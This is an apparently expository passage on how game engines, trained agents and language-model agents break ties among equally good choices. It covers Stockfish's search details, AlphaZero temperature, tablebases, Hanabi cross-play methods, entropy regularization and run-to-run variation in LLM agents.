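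The engine starts each new depth with the best move from the previous one and replaces it only if another move scores strictly higher. Suppose moves A and B have exactly equal scores at depth 20. Predicting which one Stockfish will play requires knowing which ranked first at depth 19, and that may in turn depend on depth 18. Stockfish may end up playing A because a shallow search preferred it for a reason that deeper search has since shown to be irrelevant.

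If several moves could become the best found so far, the choice also depends on the order in which Stockfish searches them. Stockfish orders moves using statistics on which ones have worked well in the search so far. According to a comment in the code, its sorting function leaves the order of low-scoring moves unspecified. The code still produces the same order every time from the same input, so a predictor can find that order by running the program but not by reading the description.

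Stockfish also has two small sources of variation deeper in the search:

- **Equal moves near the end of a line.** When a later move exactly equals the best score, Stockfish sometimes promotes it anyway. It does so only within about two plies of the current search depth or beyond, away from forced mates, and when the number of positions searched so far is a multiple of 16. NextChessMove, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reproduces the note explaining the change. The aim was to avoid missing good moves, and the programmers deliberately left the logic near the root, the position on the board, unchanged.
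- **Draws.** Most draws that the main search finds score either −1 or +1 in Stockfish's smallest units, instead of exactly 0. The code says this is to avoid "3-fold blindness", a problem with draws by repetition. In 2019, according to konsolas (2019), in *Why does stockfish randomise draw evaluations?*, the program did this only at depths above 3.

Stockfish can give two drawing moves slightly different scores, and the difference may decide which one it plays. This random-looking difference comes from the number of positions searched, so a predictor who runs the same version with the same settings, one thread and a fixed search depth will get the same count and the same move.

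### Why several threads make the choice irreproducible

Stockfish usually runs several threads, which are parallel copies of the search. They share a hash table, which stores positions that any of them has already examined. In *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*, stavros compared one thread with two on an old phone with a single processor core. With one thread, Stockfish gave the same moves and scores each time he played the first seven moves of a game. With two threads, it gave different scores and sometimes different moves.

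Other programmers explained that the operating system switches between threads at slightly different moments on each run. A thread may therefore find a useful result in the shared memory on one run, but on another run reach the same position before the result is stored. That can change what the thread searches next, and a tiny change in a score is enough to reverse a near-tie.

The threads then vote on the move, using a method that Stockfish adopted in 2018 (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20180808-1534*, 2018). Each thread votes for its best move, and its vote counts for more the deeper it has searched and the further its score is above the lowest thread's score. If half the threads vote for A and half for B, the result can depend on which of them finished one more round before time ran out. VandeVondele later changed which thread's analysis the program displays when several agree on the winning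 move, but this did not affect how well it plays (*Dev Builds » 20221202-1906*, 2022). The 2025 code skips the vote when the user sets a fixed depth or asks for several lines of play. The main thread then chooses the move, but its choice can still vary because it reads the shared memory.

A search on a single thread is repeatable only under identical conditions. In the forum discussion *Stockfish randomicity* (amchess, 2023), the user syzygy called this "a kind of fake determinism", because changing the size of the hash table is enough to produce different moves. When Stockfish manages its own time, it also stops according to the time elapsed, so on a busy computer it may finish one fewer round of search and play a different move.

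A predictor who can't reproduce the exact conditions can still estimate how likely each move is. Another participant in the discussion suggested making small changes to the starting conditions and collecting statistics over many searches. If Stockfish plays A in 700 of 1,000 such runs, the predictor can give A a probability of about 70%, provided the test conditions resemble those of the real game.

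### Deliberate randomness at lower skill levels

The discussion had started when the user amchess noticed that Stockfish did not always play the same move and attributed this to a random number in the code that selects the best move. Another programmer pointed out that this code runs only when someone has reduced Stockfish's playing strength. At full strength, the variation comes from the threads.

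Users can set a skill level from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength. According to a comment in the code, the reduced levels cover ratings from about 1320, a club player's, to 3190, well above any human's. At these levels Stockfish works out full scores for at least four moves and gives each a bonus of

(w × gap + d × r) / 128

Here w is 120 minus twice the skill level, gap is how far the move's score is below the best, d is the score difference between the best and worst candidates, capped at the value of a pawn, and r is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1. Stockfish then plays the move with the highest total of score and bonus.

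If the four candidates score 50, 40, 30 and 20 at level 10, then w is 100 and d is 30. The first part of the bonus reduces the last move's deficit from 30 points to about 7, and the random part adds between 0 and 23 points to each move, so the last move can be chosen quite often. Stockfish seeds the random numbers from the computer's clock, so someone who doesn't know the seed can predict only the probability of each move.

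This randomness is meant to produce mistakes, and it disappears in a perfect tie. If four candidates have the same score, d is zero and every bonus is zero. The code for this step accepts a later move that equals the best so far, so Stockfish always takes the fourth rather than choosing at random, as a predictor might expect it to.

### Visit counts and temperature

AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, breaks ties differently. It explores possible games one at a time and chooses according to how often it visited each move. A neural network supplies a prior, an initial probability for each move, before the search begins. At each step the search follows the move with the highest

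Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its prior, n is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to the position. c sets how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search shifts to other moves.

If two moves keep the same average result, the search visits whichever has the higher P / (1 + n), where P is the network's prior for the move and n is the number of visits it has had. Their visits therefore end up roughly in proportion to their priors. If the priors are 30% and 20% and the two moves share 1,000 visits, the first gets about 600 and the second about 400. A program that plays the most visited move will then play the first, so the prior, which comes from training, breaks the tie. In practice the average results fluctuate during the search, so the split would not be this exact.

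The program can also choose at random, with a setting called temperature, written τ. It plays move i with probability

n_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j n_j^(1/τ)

If two moves have 600 and 400 visits, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 69% and 31%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of playing the first move approaches 100%. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

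David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero sampled its moves in proportion to their visit counts when it trained against itself, and normally played the most visited move in matches. For the first 30 plies (15 moves by each side) of some games against Stockfish, they varied its openings by having it sample, at a temperature of 10, among moves whose value was within 1% of the best.

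The options multiply across turns, as in the twenty-step task. If three moves are within the limit on each of its 15 turns, AlphaZero could choose among about 14.3 million openings against an opponent whose replies are fixed.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, normally plays at a temperature of zero, which means it chooses the move its search visited most. If two moves have the same number of visits, it chooses the one with the better evaluation. Users who want more varied games can raise the temperature and exclude moves whose expected result is too far below that of the best move.

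### Equal wins in tablebases

Exact ties are especially common in endgames. An endgame tablebase records the result of perfect play from every position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build one by working backward from positions where the game is over. The Syzygy tablebases, which many engines use, cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

If only the result matters, all winning moves are tied. An engine that treated them as equal might never finish the game. With a king and rook against a king, for example, it could move the rook back and forth for as long as each position remained a theoretical win. The opponent could then claim a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

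Two common measures rank the winning moves:

- **Distance to mate** is the number of moves or plies until checkmate, if the winning side plays as fast as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible.
- **Distance to zeroing** is the number until the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win. Such a move resets the fifty-move count to zero.

Distance to mate and distance to zeroing can favor different moves even when both moves preserve the win. Suppose White can either force mate in three with a queen move or push a pawn and still be winning. A player minimizing distance to mate would move the queen, while one minimizing distance to zeroing would push the pawn, because that immediately resets the fifty-move count.

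According to a comment in Stockfish's source, minimizing distance to zeroing gives the fastest mates only in simple endgames, such as king and rook against king. In that endgame, White has no pawn to move and no piece to capture, so White can only aim for mate. In more complicated endgames, White may make a capture or pawn move that delays mate.

The moves can still tie on distance to zeroing. When Stockfish extends a winning line to show the user, it breaks these ties by subtracting one point from a move for each quiet reply it leaves the opponent and 100 points for each capture. A move that allows four quiet replies gets −4, while one that allows one quiet reply and one capture gets −101, so Stockfish shows the first. To choose the move it plays from a tablebase position, Stockfish instead searches only the moves that share the highest tablebase rank.

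Earlier in the game, the search may reach a tablebase win several moves ahead. The program scores such a win as a very large number minus the number of plies needed to reach it, which users see as about 200 pawns, according to Stockfish's documentation. Two captures that lead to winning endgames at the same ply therefore tie, even if one leads to mate much sooner, unless the search finds the mate itself.

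In a drawn position, the moves that keep the draw are tied only against a perfect opponent, as openings in tic-tac-toe are, so an engine can break the tie by considering the opponent's weaknesses. Another engine, Crafty, does this in *root.c*, as packaged by Debian. When the tablebase shows a draw, Crafty discards the losing moves and runs an ordinary search on the rest to find the one most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake.

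### Regan's finding about human players

Kenneth Regan (2012), in *When is a Law “Natural”?*, compared moves from human games with scores from the chess engine Rybka. He used a mode that fully scores as many as 50 moves, so he could see ties that a normal search would hide. When two moves had the same score and the player chose one of them, they chose the one Rybka listed first about 58% of the time.

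The players never saw Rybka's list, so its order could not have influenced their choices. The result surprised Regan, whose statistical model assumed that moves with equal scores were equally likely to be played. He compares it to a test of extrasensory perception, since the players seemed to be guessing the list's order.

He first noticed the pattern when the best two moves were tied. It also held for ties between bad moves, where he had expected it to vanish. Among moves at least a full pawn worse than the best, his counts for ties between neighbours on the list add up to 827 choices of the first-listed move and 565 of the second, or 59% for the first. For all two-move ties in the top ten, he reports that the first-listed move was chosen 58.26% of the time. The counts printed with that figure, 38,048 out of 55,306, give 69%. The total is probably a misprint for 65,306, which would match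 the percentage exactly.

Regan's explanation depends on the same stable sorting that Stockfish uses. A move that only ties the one above it stays below it on the list, so the first-listed move was usually ahead at a shallower depth. People search less deeply than engines, and may prefer that move because it also looks better to them at first sight. Regan offered this tentatively in 2012, but by 2016, in *Four Data Science Curveballs*, he gave stable sorting as the explanation.

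The slides include another odd result that fits this account. When the top two moves differed by 0.01 pawns, players who chose one of them took the higher-scored move 53–55% of the time, less often than they took the first of two tied moves:

| Difference in score (pawns) | Share choosing the first-listed move |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 57–59% |
| 0.01 | 53–55% |
| 0.02 | 58–59% |
| 0.03 | 60–61% |

A move that is ahead by 0.01 may have only just overtaken the other, in which case a shallower search would have favoured the other move. In an exact tie, the order still reflects the earlier search. Regan also found that players rated above 2700 identified the best move about 30% of the time when its score had risen by 4 to 5 pawns as the engine searched deeper, compared with 70% when it had risen by less than one. This supports the idea that people respond to what a shallow search shows, although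 it concerns best moves in general, not only ties.

Regan corrected his model with a factor whose meaning seems to have changed. In 2012, 58% was a share. With two tied moves the split was 58–42, so the second was about 0.72 times as likely as the first. His course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), cite the 2012 article but describe 0.58 as a ratio, with each tied move 0.58 times as likely as the one before it. After he had used other engines, including Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish, the ratio rose to 0.616. The three versions give different probabilities:

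| Rule | Two tied moves | Three tied moves |
|---|---|---|
| Shares reported in 2012 | 58%, 42% | 44%, 32%, 24% |
| Each move 0.58 times as likely as the last | 63%, 37% | 52%, 30%, 18% |
| Each move 0.616 times as likely as the last | 62%, 38% | 50%, 31%, 19% |

For two moves, the distinction hardly matters at the later value, because a ratio of 0.616 gives the first move a share of 1/1.616, or 0.619. At 0.58, confusing ratio and share would overstate the first move's share by about five percentage points.

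Regan's 2012 data showed no difference between strong and weak players, but according to the 2025 notes, he later found that the effect did depend on rating. He therefore replaced the fixed factor with a method that uses the engine's scores at shallower depths. When a strong engine rates two moves as equal, a forecaster can likewise run a shallower search and bet on the move it scores higher. If players choose that move 58% of the time, the bet would still lose about two times in five.

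## How training selects one policy among equals

Stockfish's source code shows how it breaks ties, but a neural network that learned to play by trial and error contains no such written rule. Its policy depends on many numbers called weights, which start at random values and change step by step during training until the network scores well. If many settings of the weights score equally well, the details of the training run determine which one the network ends up with.

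### How a training run breaks a tie

A model with two weights can show how training selects one solution among equals. Suppose the model predicts a quantity y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁ equals x₂ and y is their sum. Any two weights that add up to 2 then fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two inputs are always equal, both weights shift by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts from (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). Both models fit the training examples perfectly, but given x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.5.

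In this example, gradient descent always reaches the perfect solution nearest its starting point. This is its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. A predictor who knows the bias and the starting weights can predict the result without running the training. The order of the training examples doesn't matter here, but it can in a network with several layers, because each update changes the effect of later ones.

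An agent that learns by acting chooses its own data. Suppose a program routes a van along one of two equally good roads. It starts with an estimated value of zero for each, tries one at random, and from then on takes the road with the higher estimate. If the first trip goes north and earns a point, the program never tries the south road. If it explores by occasionally taking the other road, it will find that the roads are equally good, and something other than the first trip will have to determine which one it takes.

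### Different weights, different reasons, different behavior

Statisticians encountered this problem before neural networks became common. In 2001 Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In one of his examples, a regression can use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such regressions, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best, but each implies that different variables matter.

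In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem called underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use. When they retrained networks with different random seeds, models with nearly identical test scores could differ much more on harder tests, such as recognizing corrupted images.

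Two networks may differ in their weights, in the information they rely on, or in what they do. The weights can differ without affecting the other two. For example, renumbering the 256 units in a layer and moving their connections with them changes the weights but leaves every output the same. There are about 10^507 ways to do this for one such layer.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues measured how much three sources of randomness contribute to each kind of difference. They trained networks to classify spoken letters, handwritten digits, waveforms and two sets of images. In each pool of 100 networks, they varied only the initial weights, only the order of the data, or only the dropout, which switches off random units during training. In a further pool, they varied all three.

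On the three non-image datasets, varying the initial weights usually produced the fewest networks with near-best accuracy, but those networks disagreed most about individual cases. Varying the data order or the dropout produced more near-best networks, and they agreed more. So the number of near-best models doesn't reliably show how much their behavior differs. Varying all three sources together gave results similar to varying the initial weights alone. On the images, the effects of the three sources differed much less.

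On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the near-best networks were about 86% accurate, so two typical ones were both right, and therefore agreed, on at least 72% of the images. Someone who trained one such network could use it to predict another's labels with at least that accuracy. Up to about half of the images received different labels from at least two of the networks, but this figure can make the disagreement look larger than it is, because it includes images on which only one of the 100 networks differed from the rest.

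Apicella and colleagues also estimated which input features mattered most to each network. These estimates often differed even when two networks gave the same label, but that does not prove the networks compute their answers differently.

Networks can also behave identically for different internal reasons. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, differing only in random seed, to imitate an optimal taxi driver who must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They checked every situation each network could reach and found that 82 behaved identically and always finished, while the other 18 sometimes or always failed. Among the 82, some gave more weight to the fuel level and others to the taxi's position. The capacity measure for near-optimal policies would count all 82 as one policy because they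 behave the same way in the task.

When Gross and colleagues lengthened the task, five of these policies came apart. The table gives each one's probability of finishing every job:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

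Watching the networks perform the five-job task would never have distinguished them. The experiment does not show that the different feature rankings caused the split, because the training data included no sixth job and each network had to extrapolate. A predictor who has seen only the five-job task should be much less confident about the longer one.

### Hanabi and cross-play

The clearest experiments on what training leaves undetermined use the cooperative card game Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards of each color in order, scoring one point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use a shared hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one color or one number. Three wrong plays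 end the game.

Hints are scarce, so good teams use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Two players might agree that a color hint also means "play your newest card". Another pair could give the same hint the opposite meaning and do just as well, as long as both partners agree on it.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, and its self-play score is its score with those copies. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. The difference between self-play and cross-play matters less in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game of this kind guarantees its value against any opponent. An equilibrium strategy in a coordination game does not have this guarantee. For example, if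 two players score only when they pick the same letter, a player who learned to pick A will never score with one who learned to pick B.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD, a strong Hanabi method, using four slightly different network designs and three seeds per design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

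Those 12 agents differed in design as well as seed. The researchers also used an earlier self-play agent, which they had picked for its good cross-play. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed, so changing the seed alone does not always ruin cooperation.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

The researchers' remedy, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of the game. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi changes nothing that matters, so a convention that treats red and blue differently must be arbitrary. During training, Other-Play gives each player a random relabeling of the colors. An agent that means "play your first card" by a red hint will now often have a partner who sees that hint as blue, so the code earns nothing. Formally, the agent maximizes

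E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabeling drawn at random.

In a game with ten levers, two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play trains an agent to pull one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play treats the nine as interchangeable, so its agents pull the tenth and score 0.9 every time. Someone who knows only the training method can predict the lever with 11% accuracy for self-play and 100% for Other-Play.

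In Hanabi, adding Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. But some arbitrary conventions don't depend on color. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", and relabeling the colors doesn't change that rule. Training the agents to also predict whether each card was playable raised the cross-play score with Other-Play to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 people from a board-game club play once with an Other-Play agent and once with the self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but it suggests that removing arbitrary codes helps human partners too.

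### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), by many of the same researchers, introduces a method that does not need a list of symmetries. The agent chooses its moves as if all past moves came from a fixed starting policy, while assuming that everyone will play well from now on. If the starting policy is random, an agent given the hint that a card is green learns only that the card is green.

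"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward. Self-play agents learn to use the light, but "on" means cat in about half of the runs and dog in the rest, so agents from different runs score 10 or −10 at random when paired. Off-Belief agents remove the wall and earn 5 points every time.

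The method leads to one policy because it can work backward from the end of the game. At the last turn, the assumed starting policy determines how likely each hidden hand is, and therefore the value of each move. A fixed formula turns those values into a probability for each move. Once the last turn has a definite policy, the turn before it has definite values too, and so on back to the first. The argument holds only if players move in turn. If two players act at once, as with the levers, a tie can remain.

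The first policy can be used as the starting policy for a second round of training. The second-level agent then interprets hints as if a first-level agent had given them. This brings back some conventions, but the same ones on every run.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (2020) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play (2020) | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with Other-Play and extra task (2020) | 24.06 | 22.07 |
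| Other-Play, newer network (2021) | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

At level 1, avoiding conventions altogether lowers the score by about three points. By level 4 the agents have regained those points, and the gap between self-play and cross-play is 0.34 points, compared with 2.37 for Other-Play on the same network. The 2020 rows also differ in network design, so they are not directly comparable with the later ones.

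Agents that play well with others trained by the same method do not play equally well with every partner. Level 4 averaged 16.76 points with an agent trained to imitate human players, about twice Other-Play's 8.55 but far below its score with other level 4 agents.

### Replacing a tie with known probabilities

The formula that Off-Belief Learning uses to turn values into probabilities also appears in entropy-regularized learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. For a single decision with fixed values Q(a), the agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximize

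Σ p(a) Q(a) − α Σ p(a) log p(a)

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient α sets how much randomness is worth. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so Q(a) − α log p(a) has to be the same for every action. This gives

p(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α)

This is the same rule that Stahl uses for his nearly optimal agent, with precision 1/α. The entropy term makes the solution unique. Two exactly tied actions get equal probabilities whatever the random seed, whereas without the term any split between them would be optimal.

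Suppose three actions have values 1.00, 0.99 and 0.50:

| α | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 38.1% | 23.4% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 47% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | almost 0 |

With α = 0.1, the agent gives up about 0.0065 points on average. A predictor who knows α and the values can calculate the exact probability of each action, but can guess the action correctly only 52% of the time.

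When several agents learn together, the value of each agent's actions depends on what the others do, and a small entropy bonus may leave several solutions. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an idealized form of training, there is always a level of α above which every starting point leads to the same policy.

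In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two players score 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and −2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. If either chooses action 3, they score 1. With little regularization, some runs settle on action 1 and others on action 2. This stops when the regularization strength, α, reaches a value between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, the formula gives action 3 a probability of about 44% and each of the others about 28%, for an average score of only 0.69. But the researchers then make each trained agent always take its most likely action. Both players then choose action 3 and score 1, and an observer can predict them perfectly.

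Researchers report that in Hanabi, a standard learning method with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 achieved almost perfect cross-play between seeds, better than all earlier specialized methods. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, regularization strong enough to bring every seed to the same policy made that policy extremely poor.

### Language-model agents as strangers

These methods assume that all the designers agree on how to train. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) drops that assumption and tests Hanabi agents with human-like partners built from more than 100,000 human games. Language models raise the same difficulty, because different companies train them and they work from a written description of the game.

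In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had such models play the cat-and-dog game. Most pairs scored below the 5 points they could have had by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that any code was arbitrary, then decided that the light usually meant the cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, called the opposite code "natural" and guessed the dog. The models did even worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and instead turned on the light whichever animal it saw.

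The researchers also asked models to write complete policies as computer code. Each program did well when paired with a copy of itself and clearly worse when paired with a different program, much like the early Hanabi agents. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant the cat. Others also put the cat first but treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so an unlit bulb meant the cat. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, but it helped the code-writing agents in few other games.

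Newer models are not reliably better. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although more reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In full Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives preliminary evidence of a milder problem. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when teamed with its own copies, o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own, and teams that mixed the two scored in between. Teams with such low scores may use few special conventions, so there would be fewer to conflict.

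### Knowing the method but not the seed

A predictor who knows how a developer trained an agent, but not the random seed, can estimate the probability of each action by training copies with different seeds and counting how many take it. With 100 copies, the standard error of each estimate is at most five percentage points. If all 100 take the same action, the seed probably matters little for that decision. This method works only if the predictor trains the copies the same way the developer trained the agent and repeats any selection the developer made among finished runs.

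The predictor may not need the exact code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, programmed Other-Play for the game Yokai in 22 slightly different ways, varying details such as the network design and how the initial weights were drawn. They discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. They tested only one game and one method, and they wrote all the versions themselves, so versions from independent teams might differ more.

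Cross-play is also an indirect measure of predictability. Two agents can make different moves and still score well together if the moves are nearly tied, and a single misread hint can lose them the game. A predictor who cares about particular moves should therefore count how often the copies choose the same move.

Watching the agent can make up for not knowing the seed. In the cat-and-dog game, a predictor who knows only that Alice learned by self-play has a 50% chance of guessing what her light means. After watching one round, the predictor knows her code and can read every later signal. Watching helps much less with an entropy-regularized agent, because it makes a new random choice each time.

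## How language-model agents vary between runs and resemble one another

A language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, even though its weights are fixed after training. Yet models from different companies often give very similar answers to a question that has many good ones. Anyone predicting an agent's output therefore has to consider both how much it varies and which outputs the agent favors.

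### Sampling and batching

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model calculates a score for each possible next token, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random using them. The probabilities follow the same rule as an entropy-regularized agent's, with a setting called temperature, T, in place of α, so a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens score far above the rest and their scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one has a 52.5% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and a 73% chance at 0.1. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

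Even when a language model is set to always pick its most likely next token, it often gives different outputs for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in 2025, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in many random orders, they got 102 different totals.

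A model's output can vary between runs because the server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them, even though the server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same set of requests again. Many engineers blamed the parallel processors on graphics chips, which can finish their work in a different order each time, but the calculations that a model uses to write text normally avoid this problem. A test that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

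These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. After the engineers made the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

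### From one difference to the next

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next, so one different word can change everything after it. The effect can be larger in an agent, which uses the model to operate tools such as a search engine or a calendar. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing its next command. If two runs begin with different searches, the model will read different documents in each.

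If two runs have a 90% chance of matching at each step, given that they have matched so far, they have about a 35% chance of matching for ten steps in a row. But runs that diverge can later converge. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mapped ten successful runs in which an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet in a simulated house. Five runs began by looking around, and five went straight to the first countertop. All ten later reached the second countertop and took identical actions from there. Comparing the actions at each step number would exaggerate the differences between runs, because those with an extra action at the start reach the same situations at later steps.

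Ma and colleagues therefore compare actions taken in the same situation. Their measure is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there. At the start of the saltshaker task, 20 of the 45 pairs agreed, or 44%. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the expected agreement is

A = Σ p(a)²

Variation between runs also limits how accurately anyone can predict the action. If two runs choose the same action with long-run frequency A, the most likely action has a probability between A and √A. When A is 50%, the best guess is right between 50% and 71% of the time. A predictor can therefore estimate the maximum accuracy from repeated runs without knowing why the agent varies.

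### Repeated runs of the same task

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, making 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the variation between runs came from the models.

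Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run uses email, contacts and calendar and another uses only contacts and calendar, they differ by one change out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.87. Agents varied more in the arguments they gave tools, such as a date or a search phrase. The share of arguments that two runs had in common averaged 0.69. Their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

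Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Tool sequences were less similar on these tasks than on the others (0.79 versus 0.89), and so were tool arguments (0.52 versus 0.72). If some of the variation comes from ties, we would expect this difference, because a vague request has more good responses.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search, open a document or give an answer. Ten runs on one question produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

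The settings a user chooses may not have the expected effect. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first produced the same sequence in more than 99% of runs, which is much less variation than a predictor who knew only the temperature would have expected. Its output began to vary only when Mehta also changed a second setting, top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens.

### Equal alternatives or mistakes

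If runs differed only because several actions were equally good, the variation would not affect success. Yagubyan's results for arguments fit this account. Variation in the arguments had no clear relationship to success (a correlation of 0.12, which could easily be chance), and many of the differences were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", which finds the same contact.

By contrast, agents succeeded less often when their choice of tools varied more. They succeeded in 90.2% of runs where their tool sequences were most alike and in 61.2% where they were least alike. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a run that skips a necessary tool counts as a failure and also makes the sequences less similar. Tie-breaking doesn't explain these skips, because leaving out a necessary tool is a mistake.

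Mehta also found lower accuracy where runs disagreed. The agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, but 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Difficult questions could cause both the disagreement and the errors. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link remained clear for Gemini but was weak for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude.

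A smaller test, in which each model answered 20 questions five times at each temperature, gives better evidence of ties:

| Model | Distinct sequences at temperature 0 | Distinct sequences at 0.7 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |

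Raising the temperature made every agent more varied without making any of them less accurate. The added variation therefore seems to be mostly among sequences that worked about equally well, although the test was too small to rule out a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points. GPT-5 and Llama varied even at temperature zero.

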